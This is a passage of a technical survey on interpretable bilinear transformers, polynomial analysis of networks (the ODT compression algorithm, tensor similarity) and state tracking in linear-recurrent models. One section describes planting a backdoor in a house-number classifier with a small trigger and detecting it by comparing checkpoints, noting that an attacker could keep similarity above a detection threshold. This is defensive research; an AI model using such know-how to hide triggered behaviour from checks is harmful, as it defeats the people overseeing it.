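If the head dimension (the length of each query and key) is d, the new vectors have d² entries.

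With a head dimension of 2, let the queries be q₁ = (1, 2) and q₂ = (3, 1), and the keys k₁ = (2, 1) and k₂ = (1, −1). The two scores are 4 and 2, so the attention weight is 8. The longer vectors have four entries and give the same result:

| Entries i, j | q₁⊗q₂ | k₁⊗k₂ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2, 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Sum | | | 8 |

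### Attention as a linear recurrence

After this step, the queries appear as a single factor in every term of the head's output, and the head can apply them last:

output = [Σᵣ vᵣ(k₁ᵣ⊗k₂ᵣ)ᵀ] (q₁⊗q₂)

The matrix in square brackets contains no queries. The head can build it up while reading, by adding one term per token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ(k₁ₜ⊗k₂ₜ)ᵀ

This is a linear recurrence, with S as the state and the identity as the transition matrix. The state has d rows and d² columns (if values have the same length as keys) and doesn't grow as the text gets longer.

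Suppose the token with k₁⊗k₂ = (2, −2, 1, −1) has the scalar value 1. The state after this token is (2, −2, 1, −1). The next token has the keys (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its k₁⊗k₂ is (0, 0, 1, 0), and its value is 2. The state becomes (2, −2, 3, −1). If the second token has the queries above, its output is the dot product of (3, 1, 6, 2) with the state, which is 20. Computing the attention weights directly gives 8 for the first token and 6 for the second, and the weighted sum of the values, 8 × 1 + 6 × 2, is also 20.

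Bilinear attention is therefore a kind of linear attention with longer queries and keys, so the same trained weights can run either as attention, comparing each token with all earlier ones, or as a recurrence with a fixed-size memory. Softmax attention has no exact equivalent with a fixed-size memory, because the exponential of a dot product can't be written as a finite sum of products, each pairing a function of the query with a function of the key. The recurrence's transition matrix is the identity, so the memory doesn't decay, and the head can remove earlier content only by adding a term that happens to cancel it.

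*Deep Tensor Network* (Zhang, 2023) regroups products in a similar way for a different attention formula, in which the weight between two tokens also depends on a summary of the keys. Its state needs only about d² numbers per head, compared with d³ for bilinear attention.

### Costs of a fixed-size memory

For a text of n tokens, comparing all pairs takes on the order of n²d operations per head. The recurrence takes on the order of nd³, because each token updates and reads a state with d³ entries. The d³ factor is large, but the count grows only linearly with n, so the recurrence needs fewer operations once n exceeds d². For the head dimension of 128 that Riggs uses as an example, the break-even length is 128² = 16,384 tokens. (Riggs writes 1,600, which is a slip.) At a million tokens, the recurrence would need about 60 times fewer operations.

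These estimates ignore constant factors and hardware. In Riggs's runs, softmax attention was much faster because it used a specialized GPU program. The state is also large, at about 2.1 million numbers per head with a head dimension of 128. A softmax head stores as many in keys and values for 8,192 tokens.

The fixed size also limits what a head can express. Before causal masking, its n × n table of attention weights is the product of an n × d² matrix of queries and a d² × n matrix of keys, so the table's rank can't exceed d². A softmax table can have rank n. The limit matters when a head has to keep many tokens apart. Suppose a text lists several items and later refers to each of them, and the head must give the item referred to a nonzero weight and all the others exactly 0. With a head dimension of 2, this works for at most four items, whose pairs of keys can be the four combinations of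 (1, 0) and (0, 1). With a head dimension of 128, the limit is 16,384. Softmax attention never gives a weight of exactly 0, but it can come as close as needed for any number of items.

Bilinear attention also tends to spread its weights over more tokens, because the softmax exaggerates differences between scores much more than a product does. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 6, the softmax gives the second about 55 times the weight of the first. If both of a bilinear head's scores are 2 for one token and 6 for the other, multiplying them gives weights of 4 and 36, a ratio of 9. Riggs has reported that trained bilinear models have denser attention patterns, and thinks this suits board games such as chess and Othello. With denser patterns, someone explaining a prediction has more contributing tokens to consider.

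### Normalization and routing

Multiplying activations together makes their size hard to control. Doubling the input to a bilinear attention layer multiplies the layer's output by 2⁵ = 32. If that output alone feeds a second such layer, the same doubling multiplies the second layer's output by 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Deep networks of this kind need normalization to train stably, but normalization divides a vector by its length, which is not a polynomial operation.

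The usual normalization is RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. Riggs claims that RMSNorm can also be written as a tensor network, meaning a set of small tensors joined by multiplication and summation, but leaves the details to a forthcoming explanation by Dooms. The division only rescales the output of a bilinear feed-forward layer without biases, but in attention each token has its own divisor. If the current token's divisor is m and the earlier token's is p, the earlier token's contribution is divided by m²p³, because it contains two queries from the current token and two keys and a value from the earlier one. Since p differs between tokens, normalization changes their relative influence. In the first layer, p depends only on the token's identity, so an analyst can compute it in advance, but in later layers it depends on the text.

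Riggs's 500-million-parameter models also normalize every query and key, a step that Riggs acknowledges doesn't fit the tensor form. The layer can still be computed as a recurrence, because the model normalizes each vector separately before multiplying, but it is no longer a polynomial in its input.

For *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Riggs, Dooms and their coauthors trained a small model that avoids nearly all of these exceptions. It has two attention layers with eight heads each, no feed-forward layers and 2.9 million parameters, and was trained on about four billion tokens of The Pile, a large collection of English text. Its only normalization is a division, just before the output, by a number computed from the first token's vector. The first token can attend only to itself, so this number depends on that token alone and is the same at every position. Dividing all the output scores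 by it makes a prediction more or less confident but doesn't change which tokens rank highest. The head dimension of 32 gives a rank limit of 1,024, which the model never reaches because it processes only 512 tokens at a time.

Many large models also use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain several feed-forward layers, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. This choice acts as a switch, like the one in a ReLU, so no single polynomial describes the whole computation. Riggs argues that most of the benefit of a polynomial form remains, because the computation is still polynomial once the router's choices are known. There are also far fewer combinations of choices than in a ReLU network. If each of two layers sends a token to one of eight experts, the token can take 64 routes, whereas a single ReLU layer with 64 neurons has up to 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns.

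### Changes of scale and steering

Riggs lists scale invariance among the advantages of these models. Scaling the input to a bilinear layer doesn't change the direction of its output, so the parts of the layer still contribute in the same proportions. Doubling the input to a ReLU layer with biases, by contrast, can switch neurons on or off.

The property holds for one bilinear layer without biases, but not for a whole transformer. The residual stream after a layer is x + g(x), and doubling x turns this into 2x + 4g(x), which generally points in a different direction. The property also doesn't apply to steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. One of Riggs's readers suggested that it would, then withdrew the suggestion because adding a vector changes the direction of the activations as well as their size.

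The algebra does help with steering in another way. If someone adds a vector s to the input of a bilinear layer, s affects the output only through pairwise terms, like any feature. An analyst can use the weights to compute exactly the term for s with itself and the interaction between s and any other chosen direction, but still needs a particular text to compute how s interacts with it.

### A toy language with known rules

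Riggs and Dooms proposed in 2026 to study bilinear transformers on artificial languages whose rules the researchers write. When an analysis of a model trained on real text finds no pattern, researchers can't tell whether the method failed or there was no pattern to find. With an artificial language, they have a list of what the model should have learned and can check the analysis against it.

As a first example, Riggs trained a two-layer, attention-only model on a language with two kinds of rules. Bigram rules give the probabilities of the next word based on the current word. After "alice", the next word is "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. The four skip-bigram rules also depend on a word up to eight positions earlier. For example, if "beach" appeared earlier and the current word is "big", the next word is "at".

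Multiplying the input embedding by the output matrix gives a table of how each word directly affects the score of each possible next word, and the bigram probabilities were visible in this table. The skip-bigram rules were visible in the table of attention weights between words. Two of the four rules had negative weights there, although each rule makes its final word more likely, because the head's effect on that word was also negative and the product of the two was positive. In a softmax model, a strongly negative score would mean that the head ignores the earlier word. An analyst who looks only at the attention weights of a bilinear model can therefore get the direction of an effect wrong.

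This result is modest because Riggs knew the rules in advance, and they are the same kinds of statistics that Elhage and colleagues read from softmax models trained on real text. The proposal's further goals, such as languages with nested brackets and an account of how models suppress wrong predictions, would better test whether the design makes anything new possible.

### Why larger models remain unreadable

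Later in 2026, Riggs, one of the main advocates of bilinear transformers, wrote that even one the size of GPT-2 small (a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters) could not yet be interpreted. Riggs was also trying to reverse-engineer one language task and some toy algorithmic tasks in these networks, and found this very hard despite their mathematical advantages.

The number of terms is part of the difficulty. In the two-layer model trained on The Pile, each second-layer head multiplies five vectors. Each vector is computed from a residual stream with nine contributions, one from the token itself and one from each of the eight first-layer heads. Expanding the product gives 9⁵ = 59,049 groups of terms for a single head, even without biases, whereas the feed-forward part of Sharkey's one-layer transformer had four. The researchers could detect from the weights when the model's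 computation changed during training, but they did not identify the changes.

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to break ordinary networks into terms of different degrees. Riggs expects that approach to fail on bilinear transformers too, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

An analyst therefore has to regroup the terms into fewer, more meaningful parts, and there is no standard way to do this for tensors. The closest equivalent of the eigendecomposition is the canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of terms, each built from one vector per index. A bilinear layer's neurons already form such a sum, but not necessarily the shortest or most readable one. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that finding the smallest number of terms is NP-hard, so analysts have to choose the number by rule of thumb. Even for a fixed number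 of two or more terms, a best approximation may not exist.

Riggs has said that finding a decomposition with meaningful parts has been a struggle. Riggs leans toward one that pairs each output direction with its own low-rank matrix of input interactions, reasoning that components writing to the same direction belong together. Pearce and colleagues did something similar for one output at a time, but this decomposition would also have to find the output directions.

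## Whole networks analyzed as one polynomial

A deep bilinear network computes a polynomial with far too many terms for anyone to read, but researchers can calculate some of its properties without writing it out. They have shrunk an image classifier by calculating which internal directions matter most to its polynomial, and detected a hidden change in an image classifier by calculating how closely its polynomial matches another network's.

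### How the degree grows

A bilinear layer multiplies its inputs in pairs, so its output is a polynomial of degree two. A second layer multiplies the first layer's outputs in pairs, which gives degree four. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the total degree is the product of the layers' degrees. A stack of L bilinear layers therefore reaches degree 2ᴸ, which is 8 for three layers and 4,096 for twelve.

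The number of coefficients grows much faster. Three bilinear layers of width 256 need only about 400,000 weights, but the degree-eight polynomial they compute has about 530 trillion coefficients for each output. For twelve layers, the number of entries in the full tensor is nearly 10,000 digits long.

Since all these coefficients come from the same few weights, an analyst can leave the network in layers and calculate with those. The calculation relies on inner products. The inner product of two tensors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and a tensor's inner product with itself is its squared size. Every value inside the network is a polynomial in the input and has its own tensor. If one layer multiplies two values with tensors p and q, and another layer multiplies two values with tensors r and s, then

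⟨p⊗q, r⊗s⟩ = ⟨p, r⟩⟨q, s⟩.

The inner products after a layer can therefore be computed from those before it. The analyst keeps them in a table called a Gram matrix and updates it layer by layer. For layers with 256 outputs, the table has 256 × 256 entries at every depth, however high the polynomial's degree.

For example, a network that first computes x₁x₂ and then squares the result outputs x₁²x₂². Its full tensor has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 entries, of which four are ¼ and the rest are 0, so its squared size is 4 × 1/16 = ¼. The layered calculation gets the same value using one number per layer. The interaction matrix of x₁x₂ has two entries of ½, so its squared size is ½. The second layer squares x₁x₂, which also squares the squared size, giving ½ × ½ = ¼.

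### χ-nets

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an architecture called the χ-net (chi-net), which consists of a linear input map, a stack of bilinear layers and a linear readout.

Each layer appends a constant 1 to its input, which lets the network form terms of lower degree. Without the constant, a three-layer network could contain only terms of degree eight, but real problems often depend on simpler ones.

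During training, normalization divides the network's activations by an average size computed over a batch of images. After training, this average is a fixed number, which Dooms and colleagues incorporate into the neighboring weights. The finished network is therefore an exact polynomial from its input to its output scores, unlike the larger bilinear transformers.

Dooms and colleagues developed ODT, an algorithm that ranks internal directions by their effect on the complete tensor. It has three steps, orthogonalization, diagonalization and truncation, which give it its name. Running a singular value decomposition (SVD) on each layer separately can be misleading because it doesn't account for how the layers interact. For example, if the first layer outputs two numbers of equal size and the second layer uses only one of them, the SVD would rank both as equally important, even though only one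 affects the network's output.

1. **Orthogonalization** runs from the input to the output. The algorithm flattens each layer's tensor into a matrix and factors it into a product RQ in which the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length one. Q becomes the new layer. R moves into the next layer, which uses each input twice and so absorbs R twice. The network still computes the same function, but all information about scale has moved into the readout. An error of a given size at a connection between layers now means an error of the same size in the complete tensor.

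2. **Diagonalization** runs back from the output to the input. At each connection, the algorithm computes a Gram matrix that measures how strongly the later layers use each direction. Its eigenvectors become the new directions. Each eigenvalue gives the share of the tensor's squared size that passes through its direction.

3. **Truncation** drops the directions with the smallest eigenvalues and shrinks the neighboring layers to match.

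The third step has an error bound. An L-layer χ-net written out as a tree has 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 connections, because every layer uses two copies of the one below. If the dropped directions at each connection account for at most ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of the squared size, the complete tensor changes by at most a fraction ε. A three-layer network has 15 connections, so keeping the overall error within 10% limits the loss at each connection to about 0.07%. A twelve-layer network has 8,191 connections, and the limit falls to about 0.0001%.

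The bound applies to the tensor, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the network's loss to future work. For a single input, the worst-case output error also grows with the input vector's norm raised to the power 2ᴸ. In a three-layer network, an input with norm 2 (counting the constant) can multiply the error by 2⁸ = 256.

The algorithm's running time grows linearly with depth and with the fourth power of width. Memory is the tighter limit because the algorithm writes out each layer's full tensor, which contains 29 billion numbers at the width of Llama 3.2 3B.

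### Reading a three-layer classifier

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on a classifier with three bilinear layers, each 256 wide, trained on photographs of house numbers. The network classified about 85% of test images correctly, about two percentage points below a comparable ReLU network. ODT could remove about 70% of the dimensions at the connections without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop in accuracy.

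They also compared the effective number of dimensions at each connection, a count in which weak directions contribute little:

| Connection | Layer-by-layer SVD | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Input map to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to readout | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The network as a whole uses few directions, even though no layer looks low rank when examined alone. The smallest dimension counts are partly due to the constant, which dominates the early layers. Without it, the count is about 14 at every connection, still a small fraction of 256. Dooms and colleagues believe this number reflects the complexity of the dataset.

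Interactions with the constant made up about 90% of the size of the first two layers' tensors. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so these layers mostly compute weighted sums, and the third layer does most of the multiplying of inputs by each other. This multiplication is essential, since a purely linear model gets only 23% of the house numbers right.

The network is readable because its early layers are nearly linear. Dooms and colleagues computed eigenvectors for each digit in the third layer, as Pearce and colleagues had done for a single layer, and traced them back to the pixels as if the first two layers were linear. The top eigenvector for a digit usually looked like a typical example of it, and the second like its most prominent stroke. Negative eigenvectors tended to show a stroke that would turn the digit into another one, such as the stroke that closes the top of a 5 to make a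 9.

One of their examples shows a risk in reading only the largest components. The network correctly classified an image of a 3 that looked much like a 9. The feature with the largest positive effect was for the digit 9, and 3 scored slightly higher only because many small negative features together lowered the score for 9. An analyst who kept just the top few features would have predicted the wrong digit.

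The tracing also depends on this network's early layers multiplying their inputs relatively little. If they had multiplied them more, the third layer's eigenvectors would have had no simple picture in pixel space. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have more complex interactions across layers and to be harder to interpret. They also cannot fully explain why the network's loss rose as they removed dimensions, then dipped when about 90% were gone. They suggest that the network has a core that generalizes well and a long tail of accidental correlations, and that removing only part of the tail upsets the balance.

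### When different weights give the same function

The same kind of layered calculation can compare two networks. Comparing their weights directly is unreliable because rescaling or reordering the neurons changes the weights but not the function.

Usevich and colleagues study when these are the only ways to get the same function from different weights, for networks in which each neuron raises a single projection to a power. With three inputs, two squaring neurons and two outputs, they are the only ways for almost any choice of weights. With just one output, the guarantee requires neurons that cube their input. This agrees with the earlier finding that one interaction matrix doesn't identify the features behind it, and suggests an analyst can learn more by studying several outputs together. Usevich and colleagues also prove that only finitely many essentially different sets of weights give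 the same deep network function if each pair of successive layers meets a similar condition. Their results don't transfer directly to bilinear layers. A product of two projections can be written as a difference of two squares, but the resulting weights are related in a special way, so they may be among the exceptions to "almost any".

Comparing the networks' outputs on test data avoids the problem of equivalent weights but misses any difference that the data doesn't trigger. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Riggs, Dooms and their coauthors instead compare the complete tensors A and B of the two networks. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine of the angle between them:

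sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of A's inner product with itself. The result lies between −1 and 1.

The first step is to symmetrize the tensors by averaging each one over all orderings of its input indices. This generalizes taking the symmetric part of M for a single layer, and it gives each polynomial exactly one tensor. Since two tensors have a cosine of 1 only if they point in the same direction, two networks have a similarity of 1 exactly when one network's output is a fixed positive multiple of the other's for every input.

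For deep networks, this guarantee holds in only one direction in practice. A model with two bilinear attention layers has degree 25, and 25 indices have about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orderings. Averaging over all of them would also destroy the layered form that makes the calculation feasible, so the researchers symmetrize each layer separately. A similarity of 1 still proves that the functions match, but two networks with the same function can now have a similarity below 1.

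Two networks that compute the same polynomial can even have a similarity score of 0. The network in the earlier example multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then squares the result. Another network could square x₁ and x₂ first and then multiply the squares. Both compute x₁²x₂². The interaction matrix for x₁x₂ has nonzero entries only off the diagonal, while the matrices for x₁² and x₂² have them only on the diagonal. Every inner product between the first-layer matrices of one network and those of the other is therefore 0, which makes the final similarity 0 as well.

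This conflicts with one of the researchers' own criteria, that spreading a mechanism across several layers should not affect the score. One could reply that the two networks reach the answer by different steps. Whether two models share an explanation is a separate question from whether they compute the same function, and Sun and Toneva (2026) study the first question in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

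### Averages over random inputs

The plain inner product counts every tensor entry equally, which need not match how much the networks' outputs differ. The researchers derive another version that equals the average product of the two outputs over Gaussian inputs, meaning inputs whose coordinates are independent random draws from a bell curve. For one output of a bilinear layer without biases, with interaction matrices Q and Q′, the average is

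2 Σᵢⱼ QᵢⱼQ′ᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ Qᵢᵢ)(Σᵢ Q′ᵢᵢ).

The interaction matrices of the functions x₁² and x₂² have no nonzero entry in common, so their plain similarity is 0. Under the Gaussian formula, the inner product is 1 between the two functions and 3 between each function and itself, so the similarity is 1/3. The higher value makes sense because neither output is ever negative.

The formula covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them, and it is exact for any given weights. For ordinary networks, researchers have to approximate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that passes statistics about the activation distribution from layer to layer. Its accuracy guarantee holds on average over random weights as the layers become very wide, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular trained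 network.

The average is exact, but it is taken over Gaussian inputs, which are unrealistic. A Gaussian image looks like static, while neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. The average therefore gives great weight to inputs the network will never receive. This is partly an advantage when looking for hidden behavior, since the trigger may also look unlike normal data.

The researchers checked how much the choice of inputs matters, using small bilinear networks that had to find the second-largest of four numbers. They drew the numbers from nine different distributions and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight of the distributions but fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10. That number was almost never the second-largest, so many of the weights had no effect on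 the answer but still counted toward tensor similarity. Images and text have far more structure of this kind, and the experiment doesn't show how well tensor similarity tracks behavior on them.

### Detecting a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a network shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The researchers created one by further training a house-number classifier with a single bilinear layer on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of images with the diamond. On clean images, the network still scored 85% on the training set and 81% on the test set.

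They then compared checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training, from before and after the backdoor was introduced. For each measure, they calculated a shift, defined as the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of this change minus the average similarity between those on opposite sides.

| What the researchers compared | Shift |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
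| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Complete tensors | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensor for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images gave the clearest signal, but a defender wouldn't normally know the trigger. Among the measures that don't require knowing the trigger, tensor similarity did best, especially for the affected digit. A defender who didn't know which digit the attacker had chosen could calculate the shift for all ten digits and look for the largest.

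The test requires a trusted copy of the network from before the attack for comparison. Most defenders face a harder problem, because someone who downloads a single suspicious model has no such copy. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers methods for this harder case, which search one model's weights for anomalies, and notes that the traces a backdoor leaves in the weights vary with the task and the architecture.

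A shift also isn't enough to tell whether the change was malicious. In another experiment, the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on the digits 0 to 4, then added the other digits one at a time. After adding the 9s, they continued training on the same data as a control, then removed the 9s and later brought them back. In the part of the tensor for the digit 9, the network trained after the 9s were removed resembled the one that had not yet learned them, and the control resembled the stage before it. Learning a legitimate new digit therefore produces a large shift, as learning a backdoor does, while continued training on the same data doesn't.

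A high similarity does not rule out a backdoor either. Suppose a network outputs the sum of 100 squared inputs, and an attacker adds the term x₁x₂. The plain similarity between the two versions is about 0.998, but for an input with x₁ = x₂ = 10 and zeros elsewhere, the output rises from 200 to 300. The guarantee applies only when the similarity is exactly 1, which is unlikely for any two checkpoints of a network in training. The defender therefore needs a threshold below 1, and an attacker can try to keep the similarity above that threshold.

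### Knowing when, but not what

The researchers also followed a single bilinear layer as it learned to add numbers modulo 113. Networks trained on this task often memorize the training examples first and only much later learn a rule that works on new ones, a pattern known as grokking. Tensor similarity divided the training run into three periods, corresponding to the random start, memorization and the final solution. It also showed that the network kept reorganizing after its accuracy on new examples had jumped to 100%.

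Tensor similarity showed when the changes took place, and the researchers could say what was changing because earlier work had reverse-engineered this task. Networks solve it by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies, and here the frequencies settled only near the end of training.

No such explanation was available for the two-layer attention model trained on The Pile, for which the researchers compared 101 checkpoints. Measures based on outputs or raw weights separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions. A separate test of how well the model had learned common word sequences also showed changes through most of training, which suggests that at least some of the transitions were real.

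One of the output comparisons used Gaussian inputs. If the result for a single layer carried over to this model, that comparison should have roughly agreed with tensor similarity, but it didn't. The layer-by-layer symmetrization may be part of the reason. The two networks that compute x₁²x₂² show that the measure can detect a reorganization across layers that leaves the function unchanged. Some of the transitions may therefore be changes in how the model computes its predictions rather than in the predictions. Telling these apart would require finding out what changed, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments do more to show that changes can be detected than to identify the components responsible.

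### Does compression make a network easier to explain?

Both methods rewrite a network without using information about what its parts mean. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why such rewriting might still help people understand the network. It treats an explanation as a message that must describe the network's function accurately in as few bits as possible. Part of the message describes the network's components and how they connect, and a computer can measure the length of this part. The rest explains each component to a person, and its length depends on what that person already knows.

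They illustrate the first cost with a linear classifier that has 64 inputs and scores two animals and two colors. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each component or connection takes 16. The classifier takes 2,096 bits when written as one block of 256 weights. A version with separate parts for animals and colors, in which the color part still reads some of the animal part's internal values, takes 1,824. Removing that unnecessary link eliminates one connection and eight weights, reducing the total to 1,744 bits. This last version is also the easiest to explain, because each part does one job.

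Compression generally reduces the total description length only if it saves more bits than it adds to the explanation of the components. Truncating a network with ODT leaves fewer numbers to describe, but the directions are perpendicular by construction, and each may mix several features that a person would want to keep apart. Explaining these directions could therefore take more extra bits than truncation saves. The total length is also only an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation, so reducing it doesn't always make that explanation shorter.

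Gauderis and colleagues argue that compression usually helps, drawing on a conjecture called explanatory optimism. The conjecture is that people can understand most of the important behavior of an intelligent system, because the regularities the system uses to solve a task are often the ones people use too. The house-number classifier fits it, since its main directions looked like digits and strokes. A language model, however, might use regularities that people have no concept for.

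Their formal results show that compression is certain to reduce the total cost if the method of counting bits always assigns shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. These results don't assume that the conjecture is true. The simple count in the animal example doesn't meet the condition, and designing a method that does would require already knowing which structures people find easy to understand.

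## State tracking: what a linear state update can compute

A linear-recurrent model updates its fixed-size state with a transition matrix, so algebra can show which kinds of change it can follow and which it can't, however long it trains. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use the term state tracking for the ability to work out the final state of a situation from a text that describes a series of updates to it. Examples include following a chess game from a list of moves and working out what a program does.

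### Parity with a single number

The simplest interesting case is parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It is like a light switch that every 1 flips and every 0 leaves alone. A linear recurrence can solve it with a state that consists of one number:

hₜ = a(xₜ)hₜ₋₁, with h₀ = 1, a(0) = 1 and a(1) = −1.

On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the state develops as follows:

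| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition a | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| State h | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The final state is −1, which means the number of 1s is odd, and the string contains three 1s. The method works for strings of any length because the state takes only two values.

Mamba and most similar models can't do this, because they restrict their transitions to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the state from growing out of control. Suppose a(1) is ½ and each 1 also adds 1 to the state. On a string of 1s, a state that starts at 0 becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. The right answer alternates between odd and even, but the states keep increasing by smaller and smaller amounts until the computer rounds them to the same number. If a(1) is 1 instead, the state counts the 1s, but the count grows without limit and a later part of the layer still has to work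 out whether it is odd.

In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove that this failure is general. With finite precision and any fixed number of layers, a linear-recurrent model can solve parity at all lengths only if at least one layer has a transition matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue. To remedy this in Mamba, they replace each transition value s with 2s − 1, which extends the range to −1 to 1 without extra computation. They trained models on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 256. With this change, Mamba's score rose from 0.000 to 1.000, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a transformer scored 0.022.

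### Reading eigenvalues

For a state with many coordinates, the eigenvalues of the transition matrix play the role of *a*. Processing the same token k times in a row multiplies the state's component along an eigenvector by λᵏ, where λ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

| Eigenvalue | Effect on that part of the state | Factor after 10 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps it | 1 |
| 0.9 | forgets it gradually | 0.35 |
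| 0 | erases it at once | 0 |
| −1 | flips its sign each time | 1 (but −1 after 9) |

Complex eigenvalues of size 1 come in pairs, and each pair rotates the state in a plane. Rotating by 120 degrees returns the state to its starting point after three steps, so the model can count modulo 3. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number that isn't a power of two requires complex eigenvalues, either in a single transition matrix or in a product of several.

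*Mamba-3* (2026) describes a version of Mamba with complex transitions, which its designers introduced specifically to improve state tracking. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) reports how much the rotations matter, again with 0 for guessing but now with 100 for a perfect score:

| Model | Parity | Modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 3.91 | 0.04 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.03 | 0.78 |
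| Mamba-3 with the same rotation for every token | 4.05 | 0.85 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 95.26 |

A rotation that is the same for every token doesn't help, because the angle then depends on how many tokens have passed and not on which tokens they were.

Checking the eigenvalues of each transition matrix separately can miss some of what a model can track, because the model multiplies different matrices together. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that transitions with no negative or complex eigenvalues can track some repeating patterns. For example, let the token "a" have the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and let "b" have the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The only eigenvalue of either matrix is 1. Reading "ab" applies their product, which has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and complex eigenvalues. Applying this product six times returns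 every state to its starting point. In a string made of repeated "ab", the state therefore shows whether the number of repetitions is even. This doesn't contradict the parity theorem, whose proof uses strings of a single repeated token.

### When order matters

Token order does not affect the result of parity or modular addition, but it does affect the result of many other updates. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sets x, y and z to 0, 1 and 2, then swaps x with y, y with z, and x with y again, which leaves x at 2. If the program did both x–y swaps first, they would cancel and x would stay at 0.

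Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a single diagonal layer fails at such tasks, even with complex transitions. The fact that diagonal transitions commute isn't enough to prove this, because the layer also adds a term b(x) for each token, so the resulting state can depend on token order.

Their argument considers one coordinate of the state at a time. Permutations are reversible, so two arrangements that differ now will still differ after any number of further swaps, and the model must preserve that difference. A coordinate that shrinks with some token loses the difference, and one that keeps growing or drifting eventually exceeds what the computer can represent. The only useful coordinates are therefore those that every token either rotates around some center or leaves unchanged. If all the tokens share one center, their rotations commute, so order makes no difference. If two tokens have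 different centers, some sequence of tokens shifts the state by a fixed amount every time it occurs. For example, suppose one token turns h into −h and another turns h into 2 − h. These are flips around 0 and 1, but applying the first and then the second turns h into h + 2, so a text that keeps repeating the pair drives the state toward infinity.

More layers let a diagonal model track more groups. Shakerinava and colleagues show that a model with k diagonal layers can track a group of reversible operations if and only if the group breaks down into a chain of at most k commutative steps. The permutations of three objects, for example, need two layers. Each is a cyclic shift, possibly preceded by a swap. The first layer's state flips sign at each swap, and the second layer's state rotates by 120 degrees at each shift, in a direction that depends on the first layer's sign. The model can therefore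 distinguish a shift followed by a swap, which leaves the second layer at +120 degrees, from a swap followed by a shift, which leaves it at −120 degrees.

Trained models did not find this solution. Shakerinava and colleagues trained one- and two-layer diagonal models on sequences of up to 60 permutations, and none reached 90% accuracy on sequences of 100 or more. An ordinary one-layer nonlinear recurrent network reached that accuracy on sequences of 1,000. When they started a diagonal model close to the known solution, it learned the task and handled sequences at least four times longer than those in training. A proof that an architecture can express a solution is therefore a poor guide to what a trained model has learned, although a proof that it can't express a solution still rules that solution out for trained models.

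The permutations of five objects can't be broken down into commutative steps, so no fixed number of diagonal layers can track them at every length. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal had reached a similar conclusion by showing that Mamba and its predecessor S4, like transformers, compute only functions in TC⁰, the class that circuits of constant depth can compute. Tracking five objects falls outside this class if, as most complexity theorists believe, TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. When Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained models on a version of the task, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. One layer was enough for a nonlinear recurrent network, and also for a linear one in which each token could select any transition matrix.

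### From a projection to a swap

*Flash PD-SSM* (2026) notes that a model that can select any matrix requires too much computation at scale. DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, uses a non-diagonal matrix that requires less computation, I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity, k is a unit vector and β is a number. Both k and β depend on the token.

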